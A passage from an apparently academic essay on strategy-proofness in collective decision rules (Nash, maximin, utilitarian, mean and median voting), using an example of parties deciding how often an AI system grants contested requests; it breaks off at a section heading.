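If reported gains can be negative, the constant does not prevent manipulation, because a liar can offset it by adding $s$ to its claim. With 1,000 parties and $s=0.01$, a claim of 0.51 leads to $p=0.4995$, the same outcome to four decimal places as a claim of 0.5 under the ordinary Nash rule. If the arbitrator also excludes every outcome that a party reports as worse than disagreement, the liar need only claim 0.5, and the veto has the same effect as before.

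Fain and colleagues combine a minimum utility with random choice, for voters with non-negative linear utilities. Their mechanism gives every project at least $1/\sqrt n$ of the budget, so every voter has at least that much utility if each voter's values add up to 1. It scores each division of the budget by how nearly the division satisfies the condition for the Nash outcome, and one report can change the score by at most 1. It then picks a division at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon \times \text{score}}$. No voter can gain more than $e^{2\varepsilon}-1$ by lying, even if they know all the other reports.

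This is a stronger guarantee than strategy-proofness in the large, but it needs a very large group to be useful. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, a voter can gain at most 0.105 by lying, on a scale from 0 to 1. But for two projects and a million voters, the proof only limits how far groups can fall short of their fair utility to 1.66, which is more than the whole scale. With a hundred million voters, the limit is 0.22. The mechanism may well perform better than this bound suggests, but Fain and colleagues did not test it on their data from real city votes.

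### Withholding part of the allocation

When the parties divide goods, a designer can make honesty exactly optimal by throwing some of the goods away. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, calculate the Nash division $x^*$ and then let party $i$ keep only the fraction

$$f_i = \frac{\prod_{j\ne i} v_j(x^*)}{\prod_{j\ne i} v_j(x^*_{-i})}$$

of its bundle, where $v_j$ is party $j$'s reported value and $x^*_{-i}$ is the Nash division if party $i$ is absent. The more a party's presence costs the others, the less it keeps. If doubling a bundle doubles its value, party $i$ ends up with $f_i v_i(x^*)$. The denominator doesn't depend on its report, so it wants the numerator multiplied by its own true value to be as large as possible. This is the product that the Nash rule maximises if party $i$ is honest.

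For the same reason, parties are deterred from making false claims about their outside options, provided that the true ones are worth nothing. In the computing-time example with 100 parties, an honest party keeps 0.37 of its one unit. A party that falsely claims an outside option worth 0.5 is assigned almost 1.5 units but keeps only 0.34.

Ensuring honesty wastes more utility as the group grows. The mechanism guarantees each party $(1-\frac1n)^{n-1}$ of its Nash utility, which is 1/2 for two parties and approaches $1/e$, about 37 percent, as the group grows. With a single good, each party gets exactly this share. Cole and colleagues also prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee more than $(n+1)/(2n)$, which falls from 3/4 for two parties towards 1/2. Designers can reduce the waste by accepting some lying. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*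 (2023) describes mechanisms between this one and the Nash rule, which also has an incentive ratio of 2 for divided goods.

The waste nearly disappears when many parties want each good and each party values a bundle at the sum of its parts. A second mechanism by Cole and colleagues guarantees each party at least 99 percent of its Nash utility if every good's market price is at least 100 times one party's budget. They had in mind cases like the Czech privatisation of the early 1990s, in which more than 90 percent of eligible citizens took part and bid for shares in 1,491 firms.

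An arbitrator that could withhold utility in the same way from a party to a common outcome would strongly deter false claims. With 1,000 parties, an objector that falsely claimed 0.5 would keep only about $10^{-301}$ of its utility. But the arbitrator cannot discard part of a common outcome for one party and leave it intact for everyone else. It could deny the objector access to the AI system, but the objector would still suffer from the requests the system grants to others.

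## The maximin rule for a common outcome: exaggerated losses and rare reports

Under the Nash rule, a false claim excludes some outcomes, but the number of parties favoring each one still affects the choice among the rest. Under the maximin rule, the outcome depends only on the smallest reported gain, which can come from a single party however large the group.

### Exaggerated losses

In the AI example, $n-1$ parties gain $p$ from an agreement and a lone objector gains $1-p$. Suppose the objector exaggerates its loss $k$-fold and reports $1-kp$. The maximin rule then maximises the smaller of $p$ and $1-kp$, which are equal at

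$$p = \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

The number of parties does not appear in this formula. The last column of the table gives the Nash outcome for the same lie.

| Exaggeration $k$ | $p$ under maximin, any $n$ | Objector's true utility under maximin | $p$ under Nash, $n=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The objector gains less from lying under maximin than under the Nash rule, because an honest report already secures it half of what it wants. But a small lie lowers $p$ more under maximin. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 parties object and one of them exaggerates its losses by 10 percent. Under the Nash rule, $p$ falls only from 0.9 to 0.899. Under maximin it falls from 0.5 to 0.476, as it would if the liar were the only objector.

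With fixed disagreement utilities, the objector had no reason to lie under the Nash rule as long as reported gains could not be negative. That requirement doesn't remove the incentive to lie under the maximin rule, because an objector that reports $(1-p)/k$, which is never negative, also gets $p = 1/(1+k)$. Understating all its gains works as well as exaggerating its losses, as it did when the parties were dividing a resource.

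Supporters of the requests can respond by exaggerating what they lose when the system refuses. If one party on each side exaggerates $k$-fold, $p$ returns to 1/2, but both parties report a gain of only $1-k/2$. Once $k$ exceeds 2, no outcome appears acceptable to everyone and the talks fail, even though every party would actually have gained 1/2.

### Putting reports on a common scale

An obvious remedy is to convert every report to a scale from 0 to 1, but the scale has to run from the worst option under discussion to the best. A scale from disagreement to the objector's favourite outcome would change nothing, because the false report $1-kp$ already assigns 0 to disagreement and 1 to that outcome.

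With two options, such as always granting the requests and never granting them, this largely works. If $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option, every objector's report becomes $1-p$ after rescaling, whatever $k$ was, and the rule selects $p=1/2$. If $p$ is instead the frequency with which requests are granted, utilities may be nonlinear in $p$, and the arbitrator must also require concave reports. Otherwise, an objector could lower $p$ to 0.32 by reporting $(1-p)^3$. The arbitrator must also fix the disagreement utilities, because an objector that claimed a disagreement utility of $c$ on the new scale would lower $p$ to $(1-c)/2$.

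The remedy works by ignoring the size of losses, so a party that barely minds the requests gets the same protection as one that is seriously harmed by them. For example, a party whose true gain is $1-9p$ is 3.5 worse off under the outcome $p=1/2$ than with no agreement.

With three options, a party can also lie about how much it values a compromise. Suppose the system can refuse a request, grant it with a warning or grant it outright, and the rule can mix these responses. Objectors value them at 1, 0.6 and 0, and supporters at 0, 0.6 and 1. With honest reports, the system always grants requests with a warning, and everyone's utility is 0.6. If one objector reports that it values the warning at only 0.41, the rule compensates it by refusing 16 percent of requests. The objector's true utility rises to 0.66, and each supporter's falls to 0.50. These figures are the same whether there are ten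 parties or ten million.

If one supporter tells the same lie, the warning appears to be worth only 0.41 to one party on each side. Refusing half the requests and granting the other half outright is worth 0.5 to everyone, so the rule selects that arrangement instead of the warning. Every party is then worse off than if both liars had been honest.

### Hidden approvals

Approval ballots put everyone on the same scale, but they do not prevent misreporting either. In the seven-voter example from Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, the sixth voter approves projects $b$ and $c$ but raises its utility from 1/2 to 2/3 by reporting only $b$.

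Now suppose that a thousand voters cast each of the seven ballots. If they are all honest, $a$ and $c$ still receive half the budget each. If just one of the thousand voters who approve $b$ and $c$ names only $b$, each project again receives a third. This one ballot among 7,000 moves a third of the budget and, as before, raises the liar's utility from 1/2 to 2/3. The 3,999 other voters who approve $b$ gain as much as the liar, while the 3,000 who approve only $a$ or only $c$ lose a sixth of the budget each. Under the Nash rule, by contrast, copying the ballots reduced the gain from even a very profitable lie to almost nothing.

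Maximin compares outcomes by the smallest utility and, if those are equal, by the next smallest, so counting one party's utility twice never changes which outcome is better. The outcome therefore depends on which reports exist, not on how many parties make them. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) call this property clone invariance, meaning that a voter whose preferences match those of someone who has already voted cannot change the outcome by voting honestly.

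### More options, larger gains

Aziz, Lederer and Vollen prove that the maximin rule's incentive ratio, the largest factor by which a voter can multiply their utility by lying, is proportional to the number of projects $m$. Under the Nash rule, it never exceeds 2. The maximin ratio is at most $m$ because an equal split gives every voter at least $1/m$, so maximin must guarantee at least that much, and no voter can have more than 1.

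An example with $k^2$ voters in a square grid shows that the ratio can reach $(m-2)/2$. Each row has its own project, which everyone in that row approves. The columns also have projects, but the last column needs three, and most of its voters approve only two of them, so satisfying that column takes more of the budget. With $k=10$ there are 100 voters and 22 projects. Funding the row projects gives each voter a utility of 0.100, while funding the column projects gives each at least 0.095. The rule therefore funds the row projects.

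The voter in the first corner approves of its row project and all the column projects. If it reports approving only of the first column's project, the rule can no longer satisfy everyone with row projects alone. Adding that column project to the ten row projects would lower the minimum utility to 1/11, or 0.091, so the rule switches to the columns. This voter actually approves of everything the rule now funds, so its utility rises from 0.1 to 1. Each of the other 99 voters loses only about 0.005.

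Maximin allows such a large gain because it ranks budgets only by the worst-off voter's utility. Two very different budgets may give the worst-off voter almost the same utility, and a small change in one report can then decide between them. Copying every voter doesn't prevent this, so the gain remains tenfold with 100,000 voters.

### When someone else already makes the report

These examples are consistent with the earlier inference that maximin over a common outcome is strategy-proof in the large (SP-L). SP-L assumes that the others make every possible report with some positive probability, whereas copying the ballots leaves some possible ballots unused at every group size. In the seven-voter example, nobody honestly approves only $b$, but under SP-L's assumption somebody in a large enough group will.

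Clone invariance gives a simpler proof for maximin than the general theorem. Suppose that a party is considering a false report that someone else has already made. Making the same report has no more effect than staying away. An honest report is at least as good as staying away, as Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin show. If the outcome chosen without a party were better for that party than the one chosen with it, the first outcome would also rank higher when the rule counted everyone, and the rule would have selected it. A lie can therefore help only if nobody else makes the same report. If each of the others makes it independently with probability $q$, the probability that none does is

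$$(1-q)^{n-1}.$$

On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the interim gain from that lie is at most this probability. The probability falls exponentially once the group is much larger than $1/q$, whereas Azevedo and Budish's general bound falls only roughly as $n^{-1/2}$.

A group may still have to be very large. Suppose that one party in a million truly has gain $1-9p$ in the AI example, while the others have gain $p$ or $1-p$, with many of each. If an objector with gain $1-p$ reports $1-9p$ and nobody else does, $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

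| Number of parties | Chance that nobody else reports $1-9p$ | Expected gain from lying | Average $p$ if everyone is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.00002 | 0.10 |

Azevedo and Budish acknowledge that it is rarely simple to say how large a market must be for their standard to be a good guide. Under maximin, the required size depends on the rarest report worth imitating. A hundred thousand parties are far too few if only one party in a million makes that report. If parties can report any $k$ they like, there is no most demanding report, because an objector can always exaggerate more than everyone else has.

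### What this honesty is worth

The last two columns of the table fall together. An objector loses its reason to lie only because the outcome is already the one its lie would have produced. With ten million parties, $p$ is almost certain to be 0.1 whether supporters outnumber objectors by a thousand to one or the reverse. A report of $1-9p$ has the same effect whether it is honest, a lie or a mistake.

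Something similar happens in budget division. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen expect that in a large enough election, some voter will approve only the first project, another only the second and so on. Maximin must then give every project the same share, and nobody can gain by lying. In their simulations with ten projects and independent approvals, this takes a few hundred voters. A direct calculation puts the probability that all ten single-project ballots occur at about 3 percent with 100 voters and 98 percent with 500, so with 500 voters maximin would almost always divide the budget equally. This fits the simulations, in which the share of elections where somebody could gain by lying fell from 100 percent with 70 voters to 97 percent with 100.

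Voters in that position have no reason to lie, or to vote at all. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin worry that people who feel their votes don't count will stay at home or cast blank ballots, so that the result misrepresents opinion. Azevedo and Budish point out that honest reports can be useful to policymakers beyond the decision at hand. Policymakers get that benefit only if people take the trouble to report.

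Ignoring how many people share the same needs is sometimes reasonable. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin give the example of a club that must offer its members important training, where it makes sense to treat a group with identical needs as one person. They find this unacceptable for public budgets and broadcasting. For the behaviour of an AI system, whether it is reasonable probably depends on whether the rare party faces a serious harm or only has an unusual taste, and we may not be able to tell which from its report alone.

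### Limiting what parties may report

The arbitrator can cap the exaggeration factor $k$ at some value $K$. In a large group, somebody will probably report the cap, honestly or not, so the cap in effect determines the outcome. The table shows how the cap affects a party whose true gain is $1-9p$.

| Cap $K$ | $p$ when someone reports the cap | Gain from lying for an objector with true gain $1-p$ | True gain of a party with $1-9p$ |
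|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Only the cap of 9 leaves the party with the large loss better off than with no agreement, but it also gives the ordinary objector the strongest reason to lie. No cap can both protect the first party and discourage the second from lying, because the arbitrator cannot tell their reports apart.

An arbitrator can also limit misreporting by holding parties to their reports. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that, with approval ballots, nobody can gain by lying under maximin if the arbitrator bars voters from projects they claim to dislike. A voter that hides some approvals may get more from the hidden projects, but the projects it still names never give it more than its total from an honest ballot. In the seven-voter example, the liar would have access only to $b$ and would get 1/3 instead of the 1/2 it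 gets from an honest ballot. The arbitrator can exclude voters from club meetings or cable television, but not from broadcasts that anyone can receive.

Barring parties from what they claim to dislike doesn't deter them from exaggerating their losses. An objector in the AI example really does dislike what it objects to, so it would be happy to be barred from it. A bar can also hurt honest people whose circumstances change, such as a club member who reports being busy on Tuesdays and later becomes free.

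### Asking for evidence

An arbitrator that can check reports doesn't have to limit them. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) studies a decision-maker who must choose between a new policy and the status quo. Each party privately knows the policy's value to the decision-maker's objective, which may be the parties' total welfare. There are no payments, but the decision-maker can learn any party's true value at a cost.

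In the best procedure, each party either votes for or against the policy or claims a specific value for it. A vote carries a default weight, while a specific claim is reduced by the cost of checking it. The decision-maker adds up all the weights and adopts the policy if the total is positive. It checks a claim only if the claim is decisive, meaning the decision would have been different without it. If the party has lied, the decision goes against that party. Nobody gains by lying, because the decision-maker checks any lie that would change the decision.

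Suppose ten parties vote for a policy, each with a default weight of 1, and one opponent claims a loss of 14 that costs 2 to check. The claim counts as 12, which outweighs the ten votes, so the decision-maker checks it and keeps the status quo if it is true. A true loss of 11 would count as only 9, so the policy would go ahead even if the supporters gained only 1 each, for a total of 10. Parties therefore get less protection when their losses cost more to check.

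Parties with weaker preferences all receive the default weight, even when their true values differ. The parties most tempted to lie are those least likely to get the decision they want. Giving them a somewhat better chance makes lying less attractive, which lets the decision-maker check everyone else less often. Erlanson and Kleiner suggest that the European Commission might likewise credit merging companies with a standard efficiency gain without asking for documents.

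Checking only decisive claims would suit maximin well, although Erlanson and Kleiner's decision-maker adds up values. An exaggerated loss affects the maximin outcome only if it is among the most demanding reports. If everyone expects the arbitrator to check those and reports honestly, a few checks are enough, whether there are a hundred parties or ten million. But some claims may be impossible to check. Erlanson and Kleiner consider claims based on hard facts, such as a drug's cost-effectiveness, and note that the usual assumption that information can't be verified fits many cases in which people report preferences. A business can document lost revenue, but a person who finds a system's answers deeply offensive may have nothing to show. Evidence also doesn't change how much weight a rare but genuine loss receives. If one party in ten million proves that its gain is $1-9p$, the outcome is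 still 0.1 for everyone.

### Ignoring the most extreme reports

The arbitrator could instead leave out the 1 percent of parties with the smallest reported gains at each outcome and maximise the smallest gain among the rest. One party's exaggeration then matters only if the number of other parties with equally demanding reports exactly equals the number left out. If each of a million parties independently has a 1 percent chance of making such a report, the probability of this is about 0.4 percent.

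But this gives small groups no protection. If fewer than 1 percent of the parties object in the AI example, the rule selects $p=1$. With ten million parties, almost 100,000 people could truly have gain $1-9p$ and end up 8 worse off than with no agreement. A single liar loses most of its influence, but an organised group does not. A group just above the cut-off can hold $p$ down to 0.1, so a group just below it has a strong reason to recruit people who will falsely make the same claim.

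A rule can also take account of how many parties support each option without using a cut-off. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, which Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin favour, each voter controls an equal part of the budget, and the rule spends it on whichever of that voter's approved projects have the most support from others. The rule is exactly strategy-proof for any number of voters, and it guarantees a group with identical preferences at least its proportional share. In the AI example, if the two options are always granting and never granting, $p$ is $(n-1)/n$, so a lone objector among a thousand parties has a utility of 0.001.

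Aziz, Lederer and Vollen report that Brandl and colleagues proved that a strategy-proof rule for dividing a budget, which gives voters no incentive to misreport, cannot both avoid waste and give every voter something. The conditional utilitarian rule can be wasteful, and the waste in its worst case increases as the group grows. In a construction by Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin with 1,000 voters, another division of the budget would give every voter at least 3.5 times as much as the rule does.

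## Sums, averages and medians: small individual gains and large combined distortion

Under the maximin rule, a single extreme report can determine the outcome in a group of any size. The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's reports, so a liar has to outweigh all the other parties. In the AI example, suppose the lone objector exaggerates its loss $k$-fold and reports $1-kp$. The sum of reported utilities is then

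$$(n-1)p + 1 - kp = 1 + (n-1-k)\,p.$$

If $k$ exceeds $n-1$, the rule selects $p=0$ instead of $p=1$, and the objector gets everything it wants. With ten parties, a tenfold exaggeration is enough. With a thousand, the objector has to claim more than 999 times its true loss, which an arbitrator may well refuse to believe. A much smaller exaggeration is enough when opinion is closely divided. If 499 of 1,000 parties object, one of them can change $p$ from 1 to 0 by exaggerating fourfold.

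A false outside option does not affect the sum. But if the arbitrator first removes every outcome that some party reports as worse than no agreement, the false claim works as a veto, as it does under the Nash rule, and claiming an outside option of $c$ lowers $p$ from 1 to $1-c$.

By capping $k$, the arbitrator can prevent a lone exaggerator from changing the outcome in a large group, but a cap doesn't prevent many parties from changing it by exaggerating at once. Suppose that nine tenths of the parties gain $p$ from the requests and the rest lose $20p$ each. With honest reports the rule selects $p=0$, because granting everything would lower the parties' average utility by 1.1. The arbitrator allows reports of up to $20p$ in either direction, so that the objectors can state their true losses. A supporter never loses by reporting a gain of $20p$, although in a group of 20 or more it cannot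 change the outcome alone. If all the supporters do this, the rule selects $p=1$. The reports then contain no information about how much each party cares, so the rule simply follows the majority.

### Reports on a common scale

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) rescale each party's utilities so that its worst option is worth 0 and its best 1, and then add them up. They show that this is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice, which no rule can satisfy together in their original form. After rescaling, one of $n$ parties can change an option's average score by at most $1/n$. With two options, a party has no reason to lie, but with three it can still misstate how much it likes the middle one, as it could under maximin.

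In the earlier example, the system can refuse a request, grant it with a warning or grant it outright. Objectors value these options at 1, 0.6 and 0, and supporters value them at 0, 0.6 and 1. If 550 of 1,000 parties are supporters, the average scores are 0.45 for refusing, 0.6 for the warning and 0.55 for granting outright, so the system chooses the warning. A supporter who gives the warning 0 lowers its average by only 0.0006, which doesn't change the outcome. But once 84 supporters do so, the system grants requests outright. If all 550 do, the warning loses even if every objector gives it 1, because its average is then only 0.45. Granting outright raises each supporter's utility from 0.6 to 1 and lowers each objector's from 0.6 to 0.

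Núñez and Laslier, in *Preference Intensity Representation*, study this kind of overstatement in large elections where voters give points to candidates and the highest total wins. They use a model by Myerson and Weber in which a voter assigns a small probability $p_{ij}$ to a tie for first place between candidates $i$ and $j$. The voter's chance of changing the winner from one to the other is $p_{ij}$ times the difference in the points the voter gives them. If the voter gives candidate $i$ a grade of $b_i$ and has utility $u_i$ when $i$ wins, the expected gain from voting is

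$$\sum_i b_i \sum_{j\ne i} p_{ij}\,(u_i-u_j).$$

The inner sum doesn't depend on the voter's grades. If it is positive, the voter should give candidate $i$ the highest possible grade, and if it is negative, the lowest. A larger electorate makes every $p_{ij}$ smaller, but this doesn't necessarily change the sign of the sum. The gain from exaggerating can therefore become negligible while exaggeration remains the best reply.

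Núñez and Laslier use this model to show that grading candidates on any finite scale has the same equilibrium outcomes as approval voting, where the only grades are 0 and 1. If voters have a fixed number of points to spread among the candidates, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as when each voter votes for one candidate. Dhillon and Mertens had also expected voters in all but very small groups to give every option either 0 or 1.

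The result fails in small groups, because one ballot can noticeably change which ties are likely. In one of Núñez and Laslier's examples, seven voters grade three candidates from 0 to 2. One voter values their favourite at 6, their second choice at 1 and their last choice at 0. Before this voter grades the second choice, that candidate has 5 points and the last choice has 6. The favourite will end up with 4, 5 or 6, each equally likely. Giving the second choice two points makes it win outright, for a utility of 1. Giving it no points lets the last choice win unless the favourite ties with it, for an expected utility of 1. Giving it one point creates a tie with the last choice that the favourite might still join, and raises the expected utility to 1.11.

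When the parties divide a resource, a single liar can gain a lot even with rescaling. Suppose every party in the computing-time example has linear utility and one of them falsely reports that 99 percent of the supply would satisfy it completely. Its reported utility per unit is then slightly higher than everyone else's, so it receives 99 percent of the supply however many parties there are. If everyone lies, the result is much fairer. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* proves that the equal-income constrained Walrasian divisions from his earlier work are also equilibria of this distortion game when reports must be concave. With a single good, these divisions give every party an equal share, which happens, for example, when each party claims that one unit is all it needs.

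### Averaging positions

Some common outcomes are points on a line, such as a tax rate or the frequency $p$ in the AI example. An arbitrator can ask each party for its favourite point and take the average. The average is the utilitarian choice if each party's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and its favourite point.

Suppose 70 percent of the parties want 0.2 and 30 percent want 0.9. If everyone is honest, the average is 0.41. This is too high for the majority and too low for the minority, so majority members gain by reporting 0 and minority members gain by reporting 1. The average of these reports is 0.30, which is still above 0.2 and below 0.9, so no party wants to change its report. This is true for ten parties or ten million. In a group of 1,000, one party can move the average by at most 0.001, and a majority member that reports 0 instead of 0.2 moves it by 0.0002.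 Together, the false reports move it by 0.11. The majority benefits because its members can understate their position by 0.2, while minority members can overstate theirs by only 0.1.

To lie well here, a party only needs to know which side of its own position the outcome will fall on.

*Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) analyses this game for parties that each have a single favourite point and like outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. There is always exactly one equilibrium outcome, and no group of parties could all benefit by changing their reports together. In a large population with equal weights, the equilibrium outcome $y$ equals the share of parties that want more than $y$. Those parties report 1 and the rest report 0, so this share is also the average report. Renault and Trannoy found in earlier work that the outcome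 converges to the same point whether or not the parties know one another's preferences.

They also calculate how far the equilibrium can be from the honest average $\mu$. Since a share $y$ of the parties wants at least $y$, the honest average is at least $y^2$. The same argument from the other end of the scale gives a lower bound, so

$$1-\sqrt{1-\mu} \;\le\; y \;\le\; \sqrt{\mu}.$$

If the honest average is 0.5, the outcome can be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.71. It reaches the upper end if 71 percent of the parties want 0.71 and the rest want 0. The relative distortion can be much larger when the honest average is close to 0. If 20 percent of the parties want 0.2 and the rest want 0, the honest average is 0.04, but the 20 percent can raise the outcome to 0.2 by reporting 1. Adding parties with the same mix of positions doesn't reduce the distortion in either case.

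### The median

In the example with 70 and 30 percent, the median position is 0.2. A party that wants 0.9 cannot raise the median by reporting 1, because its honest report is already above the median. It could change the median only by reporting a position below it, which would never move the median towards 0.9. Under Renault and Trannoy's assumption about preferences, honesty is therefore optimal for every party, whatever the others report and however few parties there are. Researchers have adapted the median for training AI systems on human feedback.

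The median achieves this because it does not depend on how far away the other positions are. It would be 0.2 whether the minority wanted 0.9 or 0.21. If 51 percent of the parties want 0 and 49 percent want 1, the median is 0, but it jumps to 1 if 2 percent of the parties switch from 0 to 1. The average moves only from 0.49 to 0.51, and strategic parties would not distort it, because they are already at the ends of the scale and cannot exaggerate further.

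Which outcome is best in the original example depends on how losses grow with distance.

| Rule | Outcome | Average distance from the parties' positions | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, honest reports | 0.41 | 0.294 | 0.103 |
| Average, equilibrium reports | 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.115 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.210 | 0.147 |

If a party's loss is proportional to its distance from the outcome, exaggeration reduces the total loss because it moves the outcome towards the median. If loss grows faster than distance, exaggeration increases the total loss, but choosing the median would increase it even more.

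An arbitrator can obtain the equilibrium outcome of averaging without anyone lying. Renault and Trannoy show that, with equal weights, this outcome is the median of the $n$ true positions and the $n-1$ fixed numbers $1/n, 2/n, \dots, (n-1)/n$. Hervé Moulin had proved in 1980 that the median remains strategy-proof when fixed numbers are included. The arbitrator can therefore ask for the parties' positions and take the median of those positions and the fixed numbers, which gives 0.30 in the example. The arbitrator still cannot obtain the average of the true positions, 0.41, because parties would exaggerate if they expected their reports to be averaged.

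The median also works less well when the outcome has several dimensions. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, point out that the separate medians for each project may not add up to the budget. If three voters each split the money equally between a different two of three projects, the median for every project is half the budget. Scaling the medians to fit the budget solves this but makes lying profitable again. In one of their examples, five voters divide 100 units among three projects. If everyone is honest, the projects receive 12.5, 12.5 and 75. One voter wants 20, 20 and 60, and gets that by reporting 35, 35 and 30.

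### Limits on one party's influence

Averaging does very well when judged only by how much individuals can gain from misreporting. Peters, Ehlers and Storcken (2004), in *Threshold Strategy-Proofness*, call a rule threshold strategy-proof if no party in a large enough group can gain more than a limited amount by voting for something other than its favourite. They assume that each party's utility changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the outcome, which may have several dimensions. They prove that a rule that treats all parties alike is threshold strategy-proof if and only if each party's influence tends to zero as the group grows.

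The median fails this test because it is strategy-proof only for parties with the single-peaked preferences described above. Suppose that 50 parties report 0.5, 50 report 1, and one more party likes 0 best, 1 almost as much and 0.5 least. If that party honestly reports 0, the median is 0.5, but if it reports 1, the median is 1. The same would be true with a million parties on each side.

Peters and colleagues find that, with at least five parties, averaging is the only rule that achieves threshold strategy-proofness with the smallest possible number of parties, treats everyone alike and respects unanimous votes. On a line, no such rule can limit influence further. The outcome must be 0 if everyone votes for 0 and 1 if everyone votes for 1, so when $n$ parties switch from 0 to 1 one after another, at least one must move the outcome by $1/n$ or more. Under averaging, no party moves it by more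 than $1/n$. Yet with the 70 and 30 percent in the example, averaging gives an outcome 0.11 away from the honest one in a group of any size.

### Whether a taste for honesty is enough

These equilibria assume that parties exaggerate even when they have almost nothing to gain. If lying slightly lowers a party's utility, perhaps because people feel guilty about it, honesty should return once the group is large enough. Suppose that a party's utility falls by the distance between the outcome and its position, and by a further $d^2/100$ if it misstates that position by $d$. The lie moves the outcome by $d/n$, so the best misstatement is $d=50/n$, or the most the scale allows if that is less. In the example with 70 and 30 percent, this gives the following results.

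| Number of parties | Majority reports | Minority reports | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.195 | 0.905 | 0.408 |

The outcome approaches the honest average of 0.41. But in a large group, any other small motive can also outweigh the gain from influencing the outcome. Someone who gets a little satisfaction from taking a strong stand will exaggerate even if there are ten million parties, and someone who finds it tedious to work out an exact position may pick an end of the scale.

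Parties can also lie as a group. If the whole majority reports 0 and the minority stays honest, the outcome falls from 0.41 to 0.27, so each majority member gains 0.14 in a group of any size. Each member loses only 0.0004 by lying. No member has a selfish reason to take part, but a campaign can appeal to loyalty as well as self-interest. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* uses simulations to estimate how often honest voting is stable when groups can change their votes together. Of the eight voting rules compared, approval voting and adding up grades are among the most vulnerable.

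The experimental evidence on honesty is mixed. In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) assigned participants preferences over the quantity of a public good and set the quantity by averaging their votes. Renault and Trannoy describe the misrepresentation as not strong and the outcome as between the honest and the strategic one. Puppe and Rollmann cite the same experiment as support for the prediction of extreme votes. Both descriptions could be accurate if many participants exaggerated but few went as far as theory predicts.

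In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, 120 participants divided a budget among three projects in groups of five. Under averaging, none of the 288 group decisions matched the outcome that honest reports would have produced, and fewer than 3 percent matched the main predicted equilibrium. Under the scaled median, 14 percent of decisions matched the honest outcome. One liar is enough to prevent an honest outcome, so the result under averaging doesn't mean that everyone lied.

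Puppe and Rollmann's results for the scaled median test the taste for honesty more directly. Some theorists assume that people tell the truth whenever they cannot gain by lying. In two of the experiment's four sets of preferences, honesty was a best reply for everyone if the others were honest. Yet participants whose votes could not improve the outcome often misreported, and Puppe and Rollmann conclude that their data do not support the assumption. But an experiment with groups of five is weak evidence about averaging among thousands, because each of the five votes can move the average by up to a fifth of the scale.

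For larger groups, the evidence comes from outside the laboratory. French firms had to pay a training tax but could choose which schools and programmes received it, so the overall division of the money was a weighted average of their choices. Renault and Trannoy report that firms typically gave their whole payment to one institution, and that small firms, which had the least influence on the total, were especially likely to do so. The theory predicts this for parties with no preference for honesty, although a small firm might also find it simpler to deal with one school.

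Voters seem to be more restrained. Núñez and Laslier cite experiments with graded ballots, including one that compared a scale from 0 to 10 with approval voting. Voters did not concentrate on the extreme grades, even though doing so would have given their ballots the most weight. The same candidate tended to win under the different scales, so it is hard to tell from these elections how much voters' restraint affected the result.

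## Unanimous consent and compensation when losses are private

Under the rules so far, a party that stood to lose from an agreement could only try to change the outcome. If the parties can pay one another, those who gain can compensate those who lose. According to the Coase theorem, parties who can bargain without cost will then always reach an efficient agreement, meaning one whose total gains exceed its total losses. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that this fails in large groups if any party may refuse and only the party itself knows what it would lose. When losses are independent, the probability of an efficient agreement goes to zero as the number of parties grows.

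### A plant that every resident can veto

The standard example comes from Rob (1989), *Pollution claim settlements under private information*. A firm wants to build a plant that will pollute a town. Each resident privately knows their own loss and can veto the plant, so the firm has to offer compensation. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, compares Rob's result with another early one by Mailath and Postlewaite. Rob studies the procedure a profit-maximising firm would choose, while Mailath and Postlewaite consider every procedure that meets three requirements. Honesty must be each resident's best choice if the others are honest, each resident must expect to be no worse off than without the plant, and the plant's revenue must cover the compensation.

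By the revelation principle, an arbitrator who asks for honest reports can reproduce any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure by making the parties' moves for them. So if no procedure based on honest reports works, no other procedure works either, including those that allow haggling or bluffing.

Suppose losses are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the plant is worth 0.75 per resident. The average loss is 0.5, so in a large town the plant is almost certainly efficient. The firm proposes to build whenever the claimed losses add up to less than the plant's value. With 100 residents, it will almost certainly build even if one of them claims the maximum loss of 1. A resident who really loses 1 will consent only if they expect about 1 in compensation. Any other resident can make the same claim and collect the same amount, with almost no risk of stopping the plant. To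 keep residents honest, the firm therefore has to pay each of them about 1, which is more than the 0.75 per resident that the plant is worth.

### Virtual losses

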